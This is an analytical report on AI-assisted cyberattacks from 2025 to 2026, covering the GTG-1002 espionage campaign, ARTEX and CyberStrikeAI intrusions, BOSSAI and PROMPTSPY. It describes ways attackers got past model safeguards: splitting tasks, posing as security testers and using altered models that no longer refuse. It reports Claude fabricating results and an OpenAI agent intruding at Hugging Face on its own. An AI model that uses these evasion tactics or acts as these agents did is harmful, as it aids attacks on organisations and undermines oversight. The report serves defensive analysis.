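The best attempt to describe a larger group is a June 2026 study by Guru and colleagues at Anthropic. They examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated systems and human investigators had found the accounts, and the study included only those with enough detail to analyse. The company summarised what each user had done and matched it to techniques in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, which produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques.

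Most of these users wanted help preparing attacks. 69 percent (574 users) used Claude to develop capabilities, which included malware for 560 of them. About 65 percent wanted to disguise files or code. Far fewer used AI inside a victim's network. Only 54 users, or 6.5 percent, used it for lateral movement, which means getting from one machine to others and which took the freight company's attackers so long.

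Guru and colleagues also gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100, adding points for how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. The share of users with a medium score or higher rose from 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the second. Over the same period, requests for help with finding accounts inside a network rose by 8.9 percent, while those for phishing fell by 8.6 percent. They take this as a sign that AI users, including people with little skill, were moving towards more dangerous parts of an attack.

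Better detection could explain some of the rise, as the paper acknowledges. Suppose that 1,000 low-risk and 500 medium-risk criminals used Claude in each half of the year. If Anthropic caught 30 percent of each group, a third of the banned users would be medium risk. If it then caught 75 percent of the medium-risk users and still 30 percent of the low-risk ones, the medium-risk share would rise to 56 percent without any change in what criminals were doing. Detection would have to improve a great deal to explain the whole rise, but nobody outside Anthropic can check how much it improved.

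The score also has limits. Because it adds its parts together, a user who built working malware but never attacked anyone could still score fairly high. It is meant to measure how concerning a case is, not to predict whether an attack would succeed. Users who sought help with lateral movement had the highest average scores, 56.4 against 46.8 for all users, but this result is less informative than it seems because the score includes the model's contribution to the harm.

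The sample leaves out anyone Anthropic did not catch and anyone who used another company's model or an open one. It cannot show what share of criminals use AI, or whether those who do are more successful than those who don't.

Verizon analysed 793 users from nearly the same data to see how unusual their techniques were. MITRE already listed 55 malicious programs or hacking tools that used the typical technique. Less than 2.5 percent of the observations involved a technique with at most one known example. Verizon reports that fewer than 1 percent of the users were high or critical risk. If its ratings match those of Guru and colleagues, almost all of the rise was from low risk to medium.

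This is good evidence that most criminals used Claude for familiar methods, but weaker evidence that none did anything new, because a catalogue of known techniques has no entry for an unknown one. Guru and colleagues similarly point out that MITRE has a number for each step of an attack, but none for an AI agent that links the steps and decides what to do next.

### Why the forums look calmer

In a study first published in March 2026, Hughes and colleagues examined criminals' own conversations and found, by contrast, that AI had done little to disrupt low-level cybercrime. Those who could already program used chatbots much as they had used search engines and cheat sheets. Beginners got little from chatbots and mostly stayed with ready-made scripts.

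AI made more difference to businesses that already depended on volume, such as spam websites, fake social media accounts and some romance scams. Even these businesses did not always make more money with it. People who ran spam websites were losing visitors to chatbots and to Google's AI summaries, so they used AI to publish more pages and make up for the lower income from each.

The researchers later extended their data to July 2026. They found that forum members had begun using Claude for coding on a large scale in January, mostly for the routine programming that any business needs. Beginners still complained that they could not get useful results. Others announced that they had finished a project with AI, but then could not make money from it.

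Much of the difference between the two studies comes from whom they sampled. Everyone in Anthropic's sample had used AI for something malicious enough to get banned. Hughes and colleagues looked at anyone who mentioned AI on an open forum, including people who were only curious. Suppose 500 of 100,000 forum members used AI for serious intrusions. They could make up most of a study like Anthropic's. But if they started discussions as often as everyone else, a random sample of 600 discussions would contain about three of theirs. The real number might be even lower, because serious attackers often keep to private groups.

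The studies also measure different things. Guru and colleagues counted what people tried to do with Claude, while Hughes and colleagues looked for changes in what criminals sold, how they worked and what they earned. Many people can ask for malware without changing the market for it, especially when the market already offers plenty. The timing is at least compatible, since Anthropic's figures rose in the six months ending in March 2026 and forum members took up AI coding in earnest that same winter.

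The sources disagree about beginners. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) says that AI can now do difficult work inside networks for less sophisticated attackers. It reports that the least skilled users sought help with about 16 techniques on average, and the most skilled with about 20. But these averages reflect what users attempted more than what they could do, because a beginner who failed at all 16 techniques would count the same as one who succeeded.

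The forum evidence may instead understate criminals' success, because people with a profitable new method may keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues answer that forum members gain money and status by selling methods that work, so guides and services should have appeared if many beginners were succeeding. This is a reasonable argument against widespread success, but a few beginners could still be succeeding unnoticed. At least one person with little skill, the British ransomware seller, was able to use AI to make a product fit to advertise. To find out how many others could do the same, and whether they earned anything, researchers would need to connect what people asked an AI model to do with what then happened to their victims.

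## Was the 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude Code something new?

The extortionist who used Claude Code stayed closely involved in the attacks. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using the same tool to spy, with much less human direction. The company labelled the group GTG-1002 and said with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes attacks on about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic believed this was the first documented cyberattack to run at scale largely without human intervention, but several security researchers doubted this within days.

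### How the operation worked

The group first built an agent framework around Claude Code. The framework broke each intrusion into small jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. It also tracked progress, collected the results and moved the attack from one phase to the next. Claude operated hacking tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI models to other software.

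Splitting up the work also helped the group get past Anthropic's safeguards, because a request to test one password can look harmless on its own. The operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms that were testing clients' defences. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told a congressional hearing in December 2025 that the group spread the jobs across many accounts and hid its location behind a network it controlled (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

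Anthropic divides the operation into six phases. In the first, a human entered a target. Claude then scouted several targets at once, listing their systems and looking for weaknesses. In the third phase, it tested those weaknesses and wrote exploits. In one example, Claude found a server-side request forgery flaw, which lets an outsider make a server send requests to internal systems that the outsider can't reach directly. Claude wrote an exploit and confirmed that it would work. After a human read the results and approved the attack, Claude broke in and began exploring. The whole sequence took Claude one to four hours and the human two to ten minutes.

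The fourth phase was the slow work inside the network, which few of Anthropic's 832 banned users had sought help with. Claude collected passwords and certificates, worked out which systems each one opened and used them to go further. In the fifth phase, it searched for data worth stealing. In one example involving a database, Claude copied account details, created a hidden account for later access and sorted what it had taken by its value to a spy. That took two to six hours, plus five to twenty minutes for a human to review the findings and approve what to take. The last phase was documentation, though Claude had kept notes throughout so that another operator could take over. Anthropic saw signs that the group later passed its access to other teams for longer-term spying.

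The humans therefore chose the targets and decided when to move from scouting to breaking in, whether to use stolen passwords and which data to keep. A shorter Anthropic post with the same title puts the number of critical decisions at perhaps four to six per hacking campaign. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, said in The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic’s AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) that the operator would tell Claude to continue or stop, or ask whether it was sure about something that looked wrong.

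### What the 80 to 90 percent counts

Anthropic's best-known figure is that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the "tactical" work, meaning the practical steps of the intrusions. The company based this on the speed of the activity, the number of requests and the patterns in them, but did not publish the calculation. It also describes the figure in different ways, as a share of tactical work in the full report, of the whole campaign in the shorter post and of tasks in Graham's testimony. These measures could give quite different percentages, since testing a hundred passwords might count as a hundred tasks but very little work.

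The two timed examples also don't explain why Anthropic puts the human share of the total effort at 10 to 20 percent. Together they took Claude three to ten hours and the human seven to thirty minutes, so the human accounted for only about 4 or 5 percent of the time.

The figure also excludes the work of building the framework. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Klein called this the hardest part of the whole system and said it took a lot of human labour. People also had to set up servers and connect Claude to its tools.

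This omission matters less the more often the group could reuse the framework. Suppose each intrusion takes 100 hours, of which AI does 85, and people spent 500 hours building the framework. After the first intrusion, AI has done 85 of 600 hours, or 14 percent. After thirty, it has done 2,550 of 3,500 hours, or 73 percent. The 80 to 90 percent figure is therefore weak evidence of how much skill the group needed to get started, but better evidence of how much human work it needed to continue.

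The figure also doesn't measure how much AI added, because attackers automated much of this work long before language models. If conventional software could have done 60 of those 85 hours of work, AI has replaced only 25 hours of human work. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, said on LinkedIn that outsiders couldn't tell which tasks AI had accelerated and which standard tools could have handled.

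Anthropic also corrected a claim about speed. Its shorter post originally said that the AI had made thousands of requests per second. A day later, the company changed this to thousands of requests in total, "often multiple per second". A person could not work that fast. An ordinary network scanner can easily go faster, but it cannot read an unfamiliar response and decide what to try next.

### Few breaches and invented passwords

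Most of the attacks failed. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions, and The Wall Street Journal puts the number at no more than four. The US government was not among the victims, though Anthropic would not say whether the government had been a target. CyberScoop's article opens by saying the group breached at least 30 organisations, which confuses targets with victims.

Four successes in 30 attempts would be a rate of 13 percent. Nobody has published a comparable figure for human hackers attacking the same organisations, so it is hard to say whether that rate is good or bad. It fits what the security technologist Bruce Schneier said in Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, shortly before the disclosure. When people told an AI to break into a network, he said, the results were "not zero, but they're not great".

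Claude also reported made-up passwords, exaggerated its access to systems and presented public information as secret discoveries. Some of these errors are easy to catch, because an invented password fails the first time someone tries it, although the failed login may alert defenders. Checking whether a stolen document is valuable is harder and requires someone who knows the subject. Anthropic says the operators had to validate all of Claude's results carefully. This is hard to reconcile with reviews lasting two to ten minutes, unless the published times leave out some of the checking.

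The group's tools were mostly ordinary too. It relied on open-source network scanners, password crackers and programs for attacking databases, and the code it wrote mainly connected them to Claude. Guru and colleagues add that it ran Claude Code on Kali Linux, a free operating system that comes with many such tools installed. Graham told Congress that the campaign had produced no fundamentally new attack techniques.

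### Can anyone check the story?

Anthropic did not publish indicators of compromise, such as web addresses and digital fingerprints of files. Security companies that report an attack usually do, so that others can search their own networks for the same intruder. The researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the omission left defenders with nothing to act on. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a specialist known as djnn, who objected that hardly anything in the report was verifiable and that it did not identify the tools or what the group had stolen. The article contrasts Anthropic's report with an October 2025 report on suspected Chinese hackers who used AI, in which the security company Volexity did include technical indicators.

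Klein replied that Anthropic had shared its indicators privately with technology companies, research labs and others it had agreements with. That helps those organisations defend themselves but does not let the public check Anthropic's account. The victims have not come forward publicly, and SC Media noted soon after the disclosure that no government intelligence agency had publicly confirmed who was responsible.

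MITRE ATT&CK later added an entry for the campaign, based almost entirely on Anthropic's own report. The entry therefore adds little independent confirmation, but it is useful as a description of the methods. MITRE could fit the group's actions into general categories such as scanning for vulnerabilities, using stolen logins and copying data from databases, which supports Graham's statement that the techniques were familiar.

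The attribution to China also depends on evidence that outsiders have not seen. Graham cited the network the group used to reach Claude and the similarity of its targets to those of earlier Chinese operations. The operators also worked Chinese office hours, took lunch breaks, and observed Chinese national holidays. Hackers can fake a work schedule, so the network evidence probably matters more, but Anthropic has not published it. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington said that cyberattacks are difficult to trace and accused the United States of using the issue to smear China.

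Some observers wondered why Chinese spies would use an American company's model when the company could watch them. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, suggested that they wanted to be noticed, as a message to Washington. Graham's explanation was that they wanted the best model available. Neither has proof, but Graham's explanation requires less guesswork about the group's motives.

The attribution matters for measuring uplift because a state group probably already had skilled hackers. If the attackers were amateurs, the four breaches would be much stronger evidence that AI had given them a new capability.

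### Did Anthropic have a reason to exaggerate?

The security professional Daniel Card called the report "a marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. The Stack also notes that in 2024 Anthropic's security chief claimed its Opus model could find complex vulnerabilities, but a researcher pointed out that the model seemed to have invented both the flaw and the fix in the example given.

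Anthropic did have a stake in the story. Its report advises security teams to experiment with AI for defence, which the company sells. Graham also used the case in Congress to argue for keeping advanced AI chips out of China. But LeCun had a stake too, since Meta had released open models.

Anthropic's interest in the story is a reason to check its claims, but it does not prove them false. Some of what the company disclosed was bad for its image. It admitted that spies had got past its safeguards and broken into real organisations before it stopped them. It also reported that most of the attacks had failed and that its model had invented results, which makes the story less dramatic. These details make it less likely that Anthropic invented or grossly misrepresented the campaign. They offer less support for the 80 to 90 percent figure, which involved more judgement and cannot be recalculated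 by anyone else.

### Was it only automation?

Other critics accepted that the campaign had happened but denied that it was new. Michał Woźniak, an independent security expert quoted in Tech Monitor, called it just "fancy automation". Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor, said in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* that existing frameworks and scripts could have achieved similar efficiencies.

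For much of the work, this is probably right. A script can scan a range of addresses or try a stolen password on a list of systems, but its author has to decide in advance how it will handle each kind of result. That is much harder when the task is to write an exploit for a flaw in one organisation's software, make sense of an unfamiliar database or judge which documents a spy would want. If Anthropic's account is accurate, Claude did all three and linked them together. A conventional script might have automated the scanning, but the operators would have had to do more of the interpretation themselves.

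This is why the report's defenders think the ordinary tools matter little. Tom Uren, who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, argued in *AI-Powered Espionage Will Favor China* (2025) that the innovation was the framework. Uren thought the campaign looked more like a research project on using AI for espionage than a regular intelligence operation, and that such a project could be expected to use open-source tools. Mike Wilkes, an adjunct professor at Columbia and New York University, called the attacks themselves trivial but was alarmed that AI had largely directed how they fitted together.

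Guru and colleagues at Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in 2026. The espionage group used 30 techniques, against a median of 16, but dozens of medium-risk users used as many and several low-risk users used more. Guru and colleagues attribute the group's maximum risk score to the way its AI agent linked the techniques. The score is weak evidence that the linking was special, because Anthropic designed the score and applied it to its own case.

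### New in autonomy, less so in volume and reach

The clearest new feature of GTG-1002 was its autonomy. No earlier public case involved a state group using an AI agent to carry out most of the steps in successful intrusions, and this would still be true if the agent's real share of the steps were 50 percent rather than 90. The idea was not new, since researchers at New York University had already built a similar framework that automated large parts of a ransomware attack.

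The campaign was still not fully autonomous, as Klein said, but it is less clear how much human control it needed. Claude invented some results, so some checking was necessary. But an intelligence service might want a person to approve each break-in even if the AI were perfectly reliable, because getting caught could have diplomatic consequences. The approval steps therefore don't show exactly where the AI's abilities ended.

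The evidence on volume is mixed. Klein and Graham estimated that one operator with Claude did the work of about ten people, which would be a large acceleration. But Graham called the estimate preliminary, and it presumably leaves out the people who built the framework. GTG-1002 also broke into four organisations at most, while the extortionist, whose operation had closer human involvement, may have affected 17 in a month. More autonomy therefore doesn't automatically produce more victims, though the spies may have chosen harder targets, so the comparison doesn't show that their method was worse.

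If the estimate is right, ten such operators could do the work of a hundred hackers. They might not steal ten times as many useful secrets, because other steps could still limit them. Claude eased one likely bottleneck by sorting the stolen data, but people still had to check its findings and maintain access afterwards. Uren expects the method to suit attackers who can fail against one victim and try another, such as ransomware gangs or states that steal commercial secrets from many companies. It suits an agency with a single well-guarded target much less, because one clumsy attempt could ruin the operation.

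Anthropic's monitoring also limited the campaign's volume. The company detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack and banned the accounts over the next ten days. David Sancho of the security company Trend Micro argued in Tech Monitor that any attack run on a commercial model can be stopped this way. Attackers can avoid this by running a weaker model on their own computers or by choosing a different provider. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that a Chinese-speaking attacker later chose DeepSeek.

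There is little sign that the campaign gave anyone a new capability. Professional security testers routinely look for flaws like the one in Anthropic's example, though the organisation that had it may not have known about it. Anthropic does not report that Claude got into any system that skilled humans could not have entered. China's state hackers had been breaking into companies and governments for many years, so the attacks were probably not new to the attacker either.

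Anthropic warned that less experienced groups could now carry out attacks like these. GTG-1002 is poor evidence for this, because the group was well-resourced and had to build the hardest part, the framework, itself. Free frameworks such as PentAGI have since reduced the need to build one, but a beginner using them still has to recognise when the AI is wrong.

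## How much did AI do in the intrusions reported in 2026?

GTG-1002, the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign, had to build its own framework, but a year later attackers could download one. They quickly adopted CyberStrikeAI and ARTEX, which were developed for authorised security testing. Microsoft saw a China-aligned group use ARTEX along with stolen login details for a cloud backup product, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* (2026). Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026) reports that a second, financially motivated group began using ARTEX against financial firms in October.

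ARTEX's developer removed it from the code-sharing site GitHub soon after the abuse began, according to Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026). The owner of CyberStrikeAI discontinued it in November. Neither step removed the copies that attackers already had.

Cybersecurity Dive reports that by September, Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, thought it safe to assume that all attackers were using AI in some way and benefiting from it. Attackers varied widely in how much of the work they gave it.

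### What the AI ran and what people still did

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a group, GTG-20006, that spied on Ukrainian and European governments, diplomats and makers of military drones. Anthropic links it to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. Such groups usually write their own malware, use it until security companies learn to recognise it, and then have to rewrite it. GTG-20006 used AI agents to do the rewriting. The agents checked whether any security product had detected the malware, and if so they changed it, rebuilt it and checked again until no product detected it.

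If security companies need one day to recognise a new version of malware and a programmer then needs seven days to write the next, the malware goes undetected for one day in eight. If an agent can rebuild it in an hour, it goes undetected for 24 hours out of every 25. Anthropic says that, at least in theory, capable attackers can now get round detections faster than defenders can produce them. But rebuilding malware only defeats defences that look for known malicious files. Defenders can still notice when someone uses a stolen password to log in from an unusual place.

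The group's agents also registered web addresses for phishing, sent the emails, watched for victims and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. A person still chose each target and improved the agents' standing instructions when needed.

The same report covers several extortionists who Anthropic suspects are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. One of them, a French speaker in the cluster Anthropic calls GTG-50014, set up an automated search of 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and access keys that developers had left in the code. That search and a similar one on GitHub supplied the logins for most of this person's confirmed breaches. Once inside a company, the extortionists often gave the AI a broad goal, such as finding customer data, and let it write and run scripts until it had finished. They handled the business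 side, including the ransom demands, themselves.

In the most automated case, AI agents did nearly all the work. An affiliate broke into a software provider, took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, and collected login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. A login token keeps a user signed in, so a thief who copies it may not need the password. The choice of victim explains much of this speed. A software provider holds many customers' data in one place, and a thief who reaches it can take it all together, with or without AI.

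Google's September 2026 report describes an attacker who needed very little preparation. According to CyberInsider, the attacker, apparently after money, broke into an organisation's cloud systems and built a framework of AI agents there from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and some instruction files. The agents then collected thousands of logins by scanning other organisations, fixing errors as they arose and changing their internet addresses to avoid being blocked. CyberInsider says the operation took under six hours to build and launch, while SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) says the agents compromised the logins in that time. On either reading, the attacker went from an idea to a working operation within a day. Google thought the techniques themselves were not new.

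Other attempts went less well. Google also saw a China-linked espionage group try to design an agent that could study a target and decide what to do next, but the group never managed to build it. *BOSSAI*, published in November by the security company Acronis, gives the fullest account of what goes wrong. It describes a lone operator in Taiwan who built a network of 12 AI agents and aimed it at hundreds of organisations, including banks, universities and emergency services, in 11 countries. Acronis confirmed breaches at universities and emergency services and the theft of medical and other personal data.

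The operator had trouble finding a model that would cooperate. Commercial models helped build the infrastructure but refused to look for vulnerabilities or exploit them, and several asked for proof that the work was legal. Chinese open models also refused, with lectures on cyber law. The operator fell back on running "abliterated" models locally, which are copies altered to no longer refuse. These were less capable and made many mistakes, and the agents produced more material than one person could easily check. The operator had also told the agents not to ask questions, so they passed over a Honduran military base that might have been a valuable target because they judged it outside their assignment.

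These refusals are hard to reconcile with an FBI alert from the same month, which Decipher quotes. The FBI examined copies of ARTEX under attackers' control and found that most ran on Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's cheaper ones. It saw no guardrails when attackers presented the work as penetration testing. That presentation may explain the difference, since the BOSSAI operator never produced the proof the models required. Acronis doesn't know whether a forged letter of permission would have been enough. GTG-20006 got Claude to run commands on victims' systems. Refusals therefore hindered the BOSSAI operator much more than better-prepared attackers.

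### Thirteen minutes inside an internet provider

On 1 December, Microsoft published an unusually precise timeline of an attack involving CyberStrikeAI. *Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* (Maniath and Jasmin, 2026) describes how AI assistance sped up break-ins on servers running Linux, an operating system common in data centres. The main victim was an unnamed internet provider.

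The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) describes how an intruder got into an internet provider through a web application on one of its servers and found details there for connecting to a database. About seven minutes after the first command that Microsoft recovered, the intruder was looking up subscribers' names, addresses and phone numbers. Within 13 minutes, three neighbouring servers had web shells, which are small scripts that let an outsider send commands to a server. When these servers could not connect directly to the outside, the intruder found one with a different route and sent the traffic through it.

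The timeline starts with the first recovered command, so it leaves out any preparation. An attacker who had studied the provider for a month or prepared a script for this system could also have taken 13 minutes. The corrections made during the attack are better evidence of AI at work. In one example from Decipher, a database service did not respond as expected, and the next attempt changed the message format slightly and waited eight seconds for an answer instead of six. A person can make such adjustments too, but would struggle to keep making them while also copying data and spreading to other servers, which all overlapped in this attack.

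Even so, it is unclear how much the AI did. Microsoft connected the attack to CyberStrikeAI because the provider's servers had communicated with an address that hosted the framework's control panel. Decipher writes that the operation set up its new route autonomously, but Microsoft was more careful. It said that the link to the control panel "doesn't show how each action was performed" or how the operator and the AI divided the work.

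Microsoft found similar behaviour in seven more intrusions, according to ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP’s Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026). The victims included a government body, a national rail operator and two educational institutions. The attacks shared a way of labelling tasks and a quick cycle of trying, failing and fixing. Microsoft could not tie them to one operator or confirm that CyberStrikeAI was used in them.

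Three operations against organisations in Japan allow a rough comparison between heavy and light use of AI. The security company TrendAI found servers that the attackers had left exposed, containing their tools, target lists and command histories, and The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) summarises the findings. One attacker used CyberStrikeAI to divide the work among 44 agents, which tested at least 19 organisations for weaknesses in a short period in October and wrote a report on each in the same format. In another operation, a person led the attack over 24 days and used a language model to plan and write tools. In the third, an experienced attacker ran at least six campaigns between January and October and seems to have used AI only to develop tools and scripts.

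The attacker with 44 agents tested the most organisations for weaknesses with the least human effort, but testing an organisation is not the same as breaking into it. The confirmed theft in TrendAI's account, which included land records and emails, occurred in the operation that a person led. Anthropic's September report similarly found that a person directed every step in several of the most serious breaches it covered.

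### Mostly unlocked doors

In late November, Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the country's first five attacks by AI agents. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that four succeeded, two of them against operators of critical infrastructure, a category that includes electricity and water suppliers. None caused major disruption. The agency did not name the victims, and nobody knows who the attackers were. The agency gave ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI as examples of the kind of tool involved but did not say that the attackers used either.

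The Swiss rate of four successes in five attempts can't be compared with GTG-1002's far lower rate. The Swiss victims came forward voluntarily, and an organisation is much more likely to notice and report an attack that worked. If agents had also attacked 495 other Swiss organisations and failed without anyone noticing, the real success rate would be 0.8 percent.

The table compares the Swiss cases with the five others that are easiest to set side by side.

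| Case and attacker | What the AI ran | What people did | Way in | Known result | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006, suspected Russian state spies | Rebuilding malware, phishing, sorting data | Chose targets, improved the agents' instructions | Mostly tricking people into approving a sign-in | Emails from at least eight organisations, over 300,000 identity records | The group's use of Claude |
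| GTG-50014, suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Searching for logins, exploring networks, copying data | Set goals, made ransom demands | Mostly stolen logins | Over a terabyte from one company, data on about 200 customers of another | The affiliates' use of Claude |
| Google's six-hour case, apparently a profit-seeking criminal | Scanning, collecting logins, fixing errors | Assembled the framework | Known techniques, launched from a victim's cloud systems | Thousands of logins | Investigation of the break-in |
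| Internet provider, attacker unknown | Parts of the attack, share unknown | Unknown | A web application on a public server | Subscriber records | Recovered commands and the attacker's control panel |
| BOSSAI, one operator in Taiwan | Scanning and attacking | Built the system, dealt with its output | Weaknesses found by scanning | Medical and personal data | The operator's own infrastructure |
| Five Swiss cases, attackers unknown | Finding weaknesses and attacking | Unknown | Not disclosed | Four break-ins, no major disruption | Victims' reports |

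Where investigators know how the attackers got in, the methods are mostly old. Stolen logins started most of the ShinyHunters break-ins. GTG-20006 mainly tricked people into approving the attacker's sign-in on a genuine login page. In Japan, the attacker who stole the land records got into a mapping server that still had its default password, and the experienced attacker relied partly on flaws that were already public. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026 and also found old weaknesses, including passwords left in shared code and systems that asked for no password at all. According to TrendAI, AI lets attackers do more work, but that work still consists of looking for poorly secured systems.

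The list may be biased towards old methods, because investigators recognise a known flaw more easily than an unknown one. As of September, Google, which handles many serious break-ins through its subsidiary Mandiant, had seen no attacker use a fully automated process to find a zero-day and exploit it against a real target.

Human work per victim has probably fallen more than anything else. One person ran BOSSAI against hundreds of organisations, and Anthropic describes single operators handling dozens of victims at once. There is good evidence of how long individual attacks took, but the overall evidence on speed is poor. Several of the ShinyHunters break-ins took two or three hours from first access to large-scale theft or full control. But nobody has timed human attackers on the same systems, and the published cases are likely to be among the fastest.

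Cheaper labour makes more victims worth attacking, even if each pays no more than before. Suppose a gang spends $2,000 of its members' time on each small company it attacks and has a 5 percent chance of a $20,000 ransom. It loses $1,000 per attempt on average. If AI cuts the cost of the work to $200, the gang makes an average of $800 per attempt, even if it is no better at breaking in. Anthropic expects this to encourage attacks on victims that weren't worth the trouble before, much as Koch forecast. Small and medium-sized companies were among the organisations attacked in Switzerland, which fits the prediction, but five cases are too few to confirm it.

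No investigator sees a whole attack. Anthropic can see how an attacker divided the work with Claude, but often not what the victim lost or whether anyone paid. Microsoft could time the attack on the internet provider to the minute but could not tell whether a person or a model chose each step. The servers that Acronis and TrendAI examined come closest to showing both the AI's role and what happened to the victim, but attackers careless enough to leave their servers exposed may not be typical. All these companies have a commercial interest in making the attacks sound new, yet most of them described the techniques as familiar.

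### Malware that consults a model

In all these cases, the AI worked on the attackers' side and sent commands to the victim. A few malicious programs instead contact a model while running on the victim's device. The best known is PROMPTSPY, which the security company ESET discovered. It is an Android backdoor, a program that gives an outsider continuing access to the phone.

The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes how the PROMPTSPY malware uses Gemini, Google's AI model, to operate a phone. The malware sends Gemini a goal and a text description of the screen. Gemini replies with an action and a position on the screen, and the malware simulates the tap or swipe. Early reports described only one use, pinning the malicious app in the phone's list of recent apps so that it would keep running. Google found that the goal was not fixed in the program, so the developers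 could probably have used the same method for many other tasks.

A conventional program can also tap a screen, but its author has to know where each button will be. Phones differ in their menus, languages and layouts, so a script that works on one phone may fail on another. A language model can read an unfamiliar screen and find the right button, which has the useful but modest benefit of saving the author from writing a script for every phone. PROMPTSPY's other tricks did not need a language model. It could record the owner's PIN or unlock pattern and replay it later, and it placed an invisible layer over the "Uninstall" button so that pressing it did nothing.

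There is little sign that PROMPTSPY had much effect in practice. Google reports no victims, found no apps containing it in its official store, and disabled the accounts and other resources behind it. Unlike ordinary malware, this kind depends on an AI company and loses its AI functions as soon as the company cuts off its access. PROMPTSPY's developers had prepared for this and could send the program a new access key remotely, but they would still have needed a company willing to provide the model. A model small enough to run on the phone itself would remove this dependence.

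Google describes other malware that uses a model to rewrite or disguise its code, and calls much of this work experimental. GTG-20006 achieved a similar result by having AI agents rebuild its malware on the group's own systems. The group could test each version before using it, and the victim's device never had to contact an AI company. This method seems more practical for a well-organised attacker.

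### Do sophisticated attacks still need sophisticated attackers?

Anthropic's claim that they do not is partly about the attacks and partly about the people. Its report is fairly restrained about the attacks. It calls the methods familiar and says that no operation depended on an entirely new technique, although two groups, GTG-10007 and GTG-50029, also worked with previously unknown flaws. The operations were sophisticated mostly in their scale and organisation. A few people attacked many victims with custom tools and quickly made sense of what they stole.

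As for the people, GTG-20006 does not support the claim, because Russian state hackers were sophisticated long before they used AI. The ShinyHunters affiliates are a better test. Anthropic observed that the operators often may not have understood the systems they were in, and left the details to the AI. One of them went from a single stolen developer's token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Criminals could not easily buy this kind of slow work inside a network before AI, so if the operators really did not understand what they were doing, AI gave them something the criminal market had not.

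But Anthropic says only that they may not have understood, and the collective had already carried out several large thefts. The French-speaking affiliate was careless enough to expose the address of one of their own servers, but may still have been skilled. The same person also ran a search across ten rented servers and operated an online shop for stolen card details, though Anthropic does not say how much of this they could have built without Claude.

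BOSSAI also complicates the claim, because getting 12 agents to work together takes skill, even if it is not the skill of breaking into computers. Acronis compares the operator's network of agents to the systems that many professionals try to build in their own jobs. The operator had hundreds of targets, but Acronis confirmed breaches only at universities and emergency services, and the agents' errors made more work for the operator.

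The attackers in Switzerland and at the internet provider are unknown, so those cases cannot show that amateurs are now dangerous. Anthropic says that an attack's sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind it. If that's right, investigators can't tell from the sophistication of these attacks whether experts or beginners carried them out. Anthropic also chose its most notable cases, which leave out beginners who tried the same things and failed.

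Reasonable evidence supports the narrower claim that one person, or a few people with some skill, can now run a campaign that used to need a team. That is a large acceleration, and for some of these people it is also a new capability. There is much less evidence that AI lets people with little skill break into hardened targets. The two Swiss infrastructure operators may not have been hardened, since an organisation can be critical to a country and still be behind on its updates.

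### An intrusion with no criminal behind it

In the summer of 2026, an AI agent belonging to OpenAI broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. No criminal was behind it. The intrusion fits neither side of the dispute, because both sides ask what AI adds to a human attacker's abilities, whether greater speed or new capability, and without a human attacker there is no baseline for measuring uplift. The usual precautions against misuse, such as banning malicious customers or teaching a model to refuse them, are also of limited help when no customer is malicious. The incident raises the separate problem of how developers can keep their own agents under control.

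## How good is AI at finding and exploiting software flaws in tests and research?

Unlike most investigators of real intrusions, testers know how much of the work an AI model did, because they decide what it starts with and can record every step. Their results since 2024 show fast progress, but headlines often treat three separate tasks as one. The easiest is finding a flaw in a program. Building a working exploit for that flaw is harder and sometimes impossible. The third task, completing an intrusion, means getting through a whole network before its defenders react. It may not require a new flaw, since many of the attackers in 2026 logged in with stolen passwords.

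### How people found flaws before

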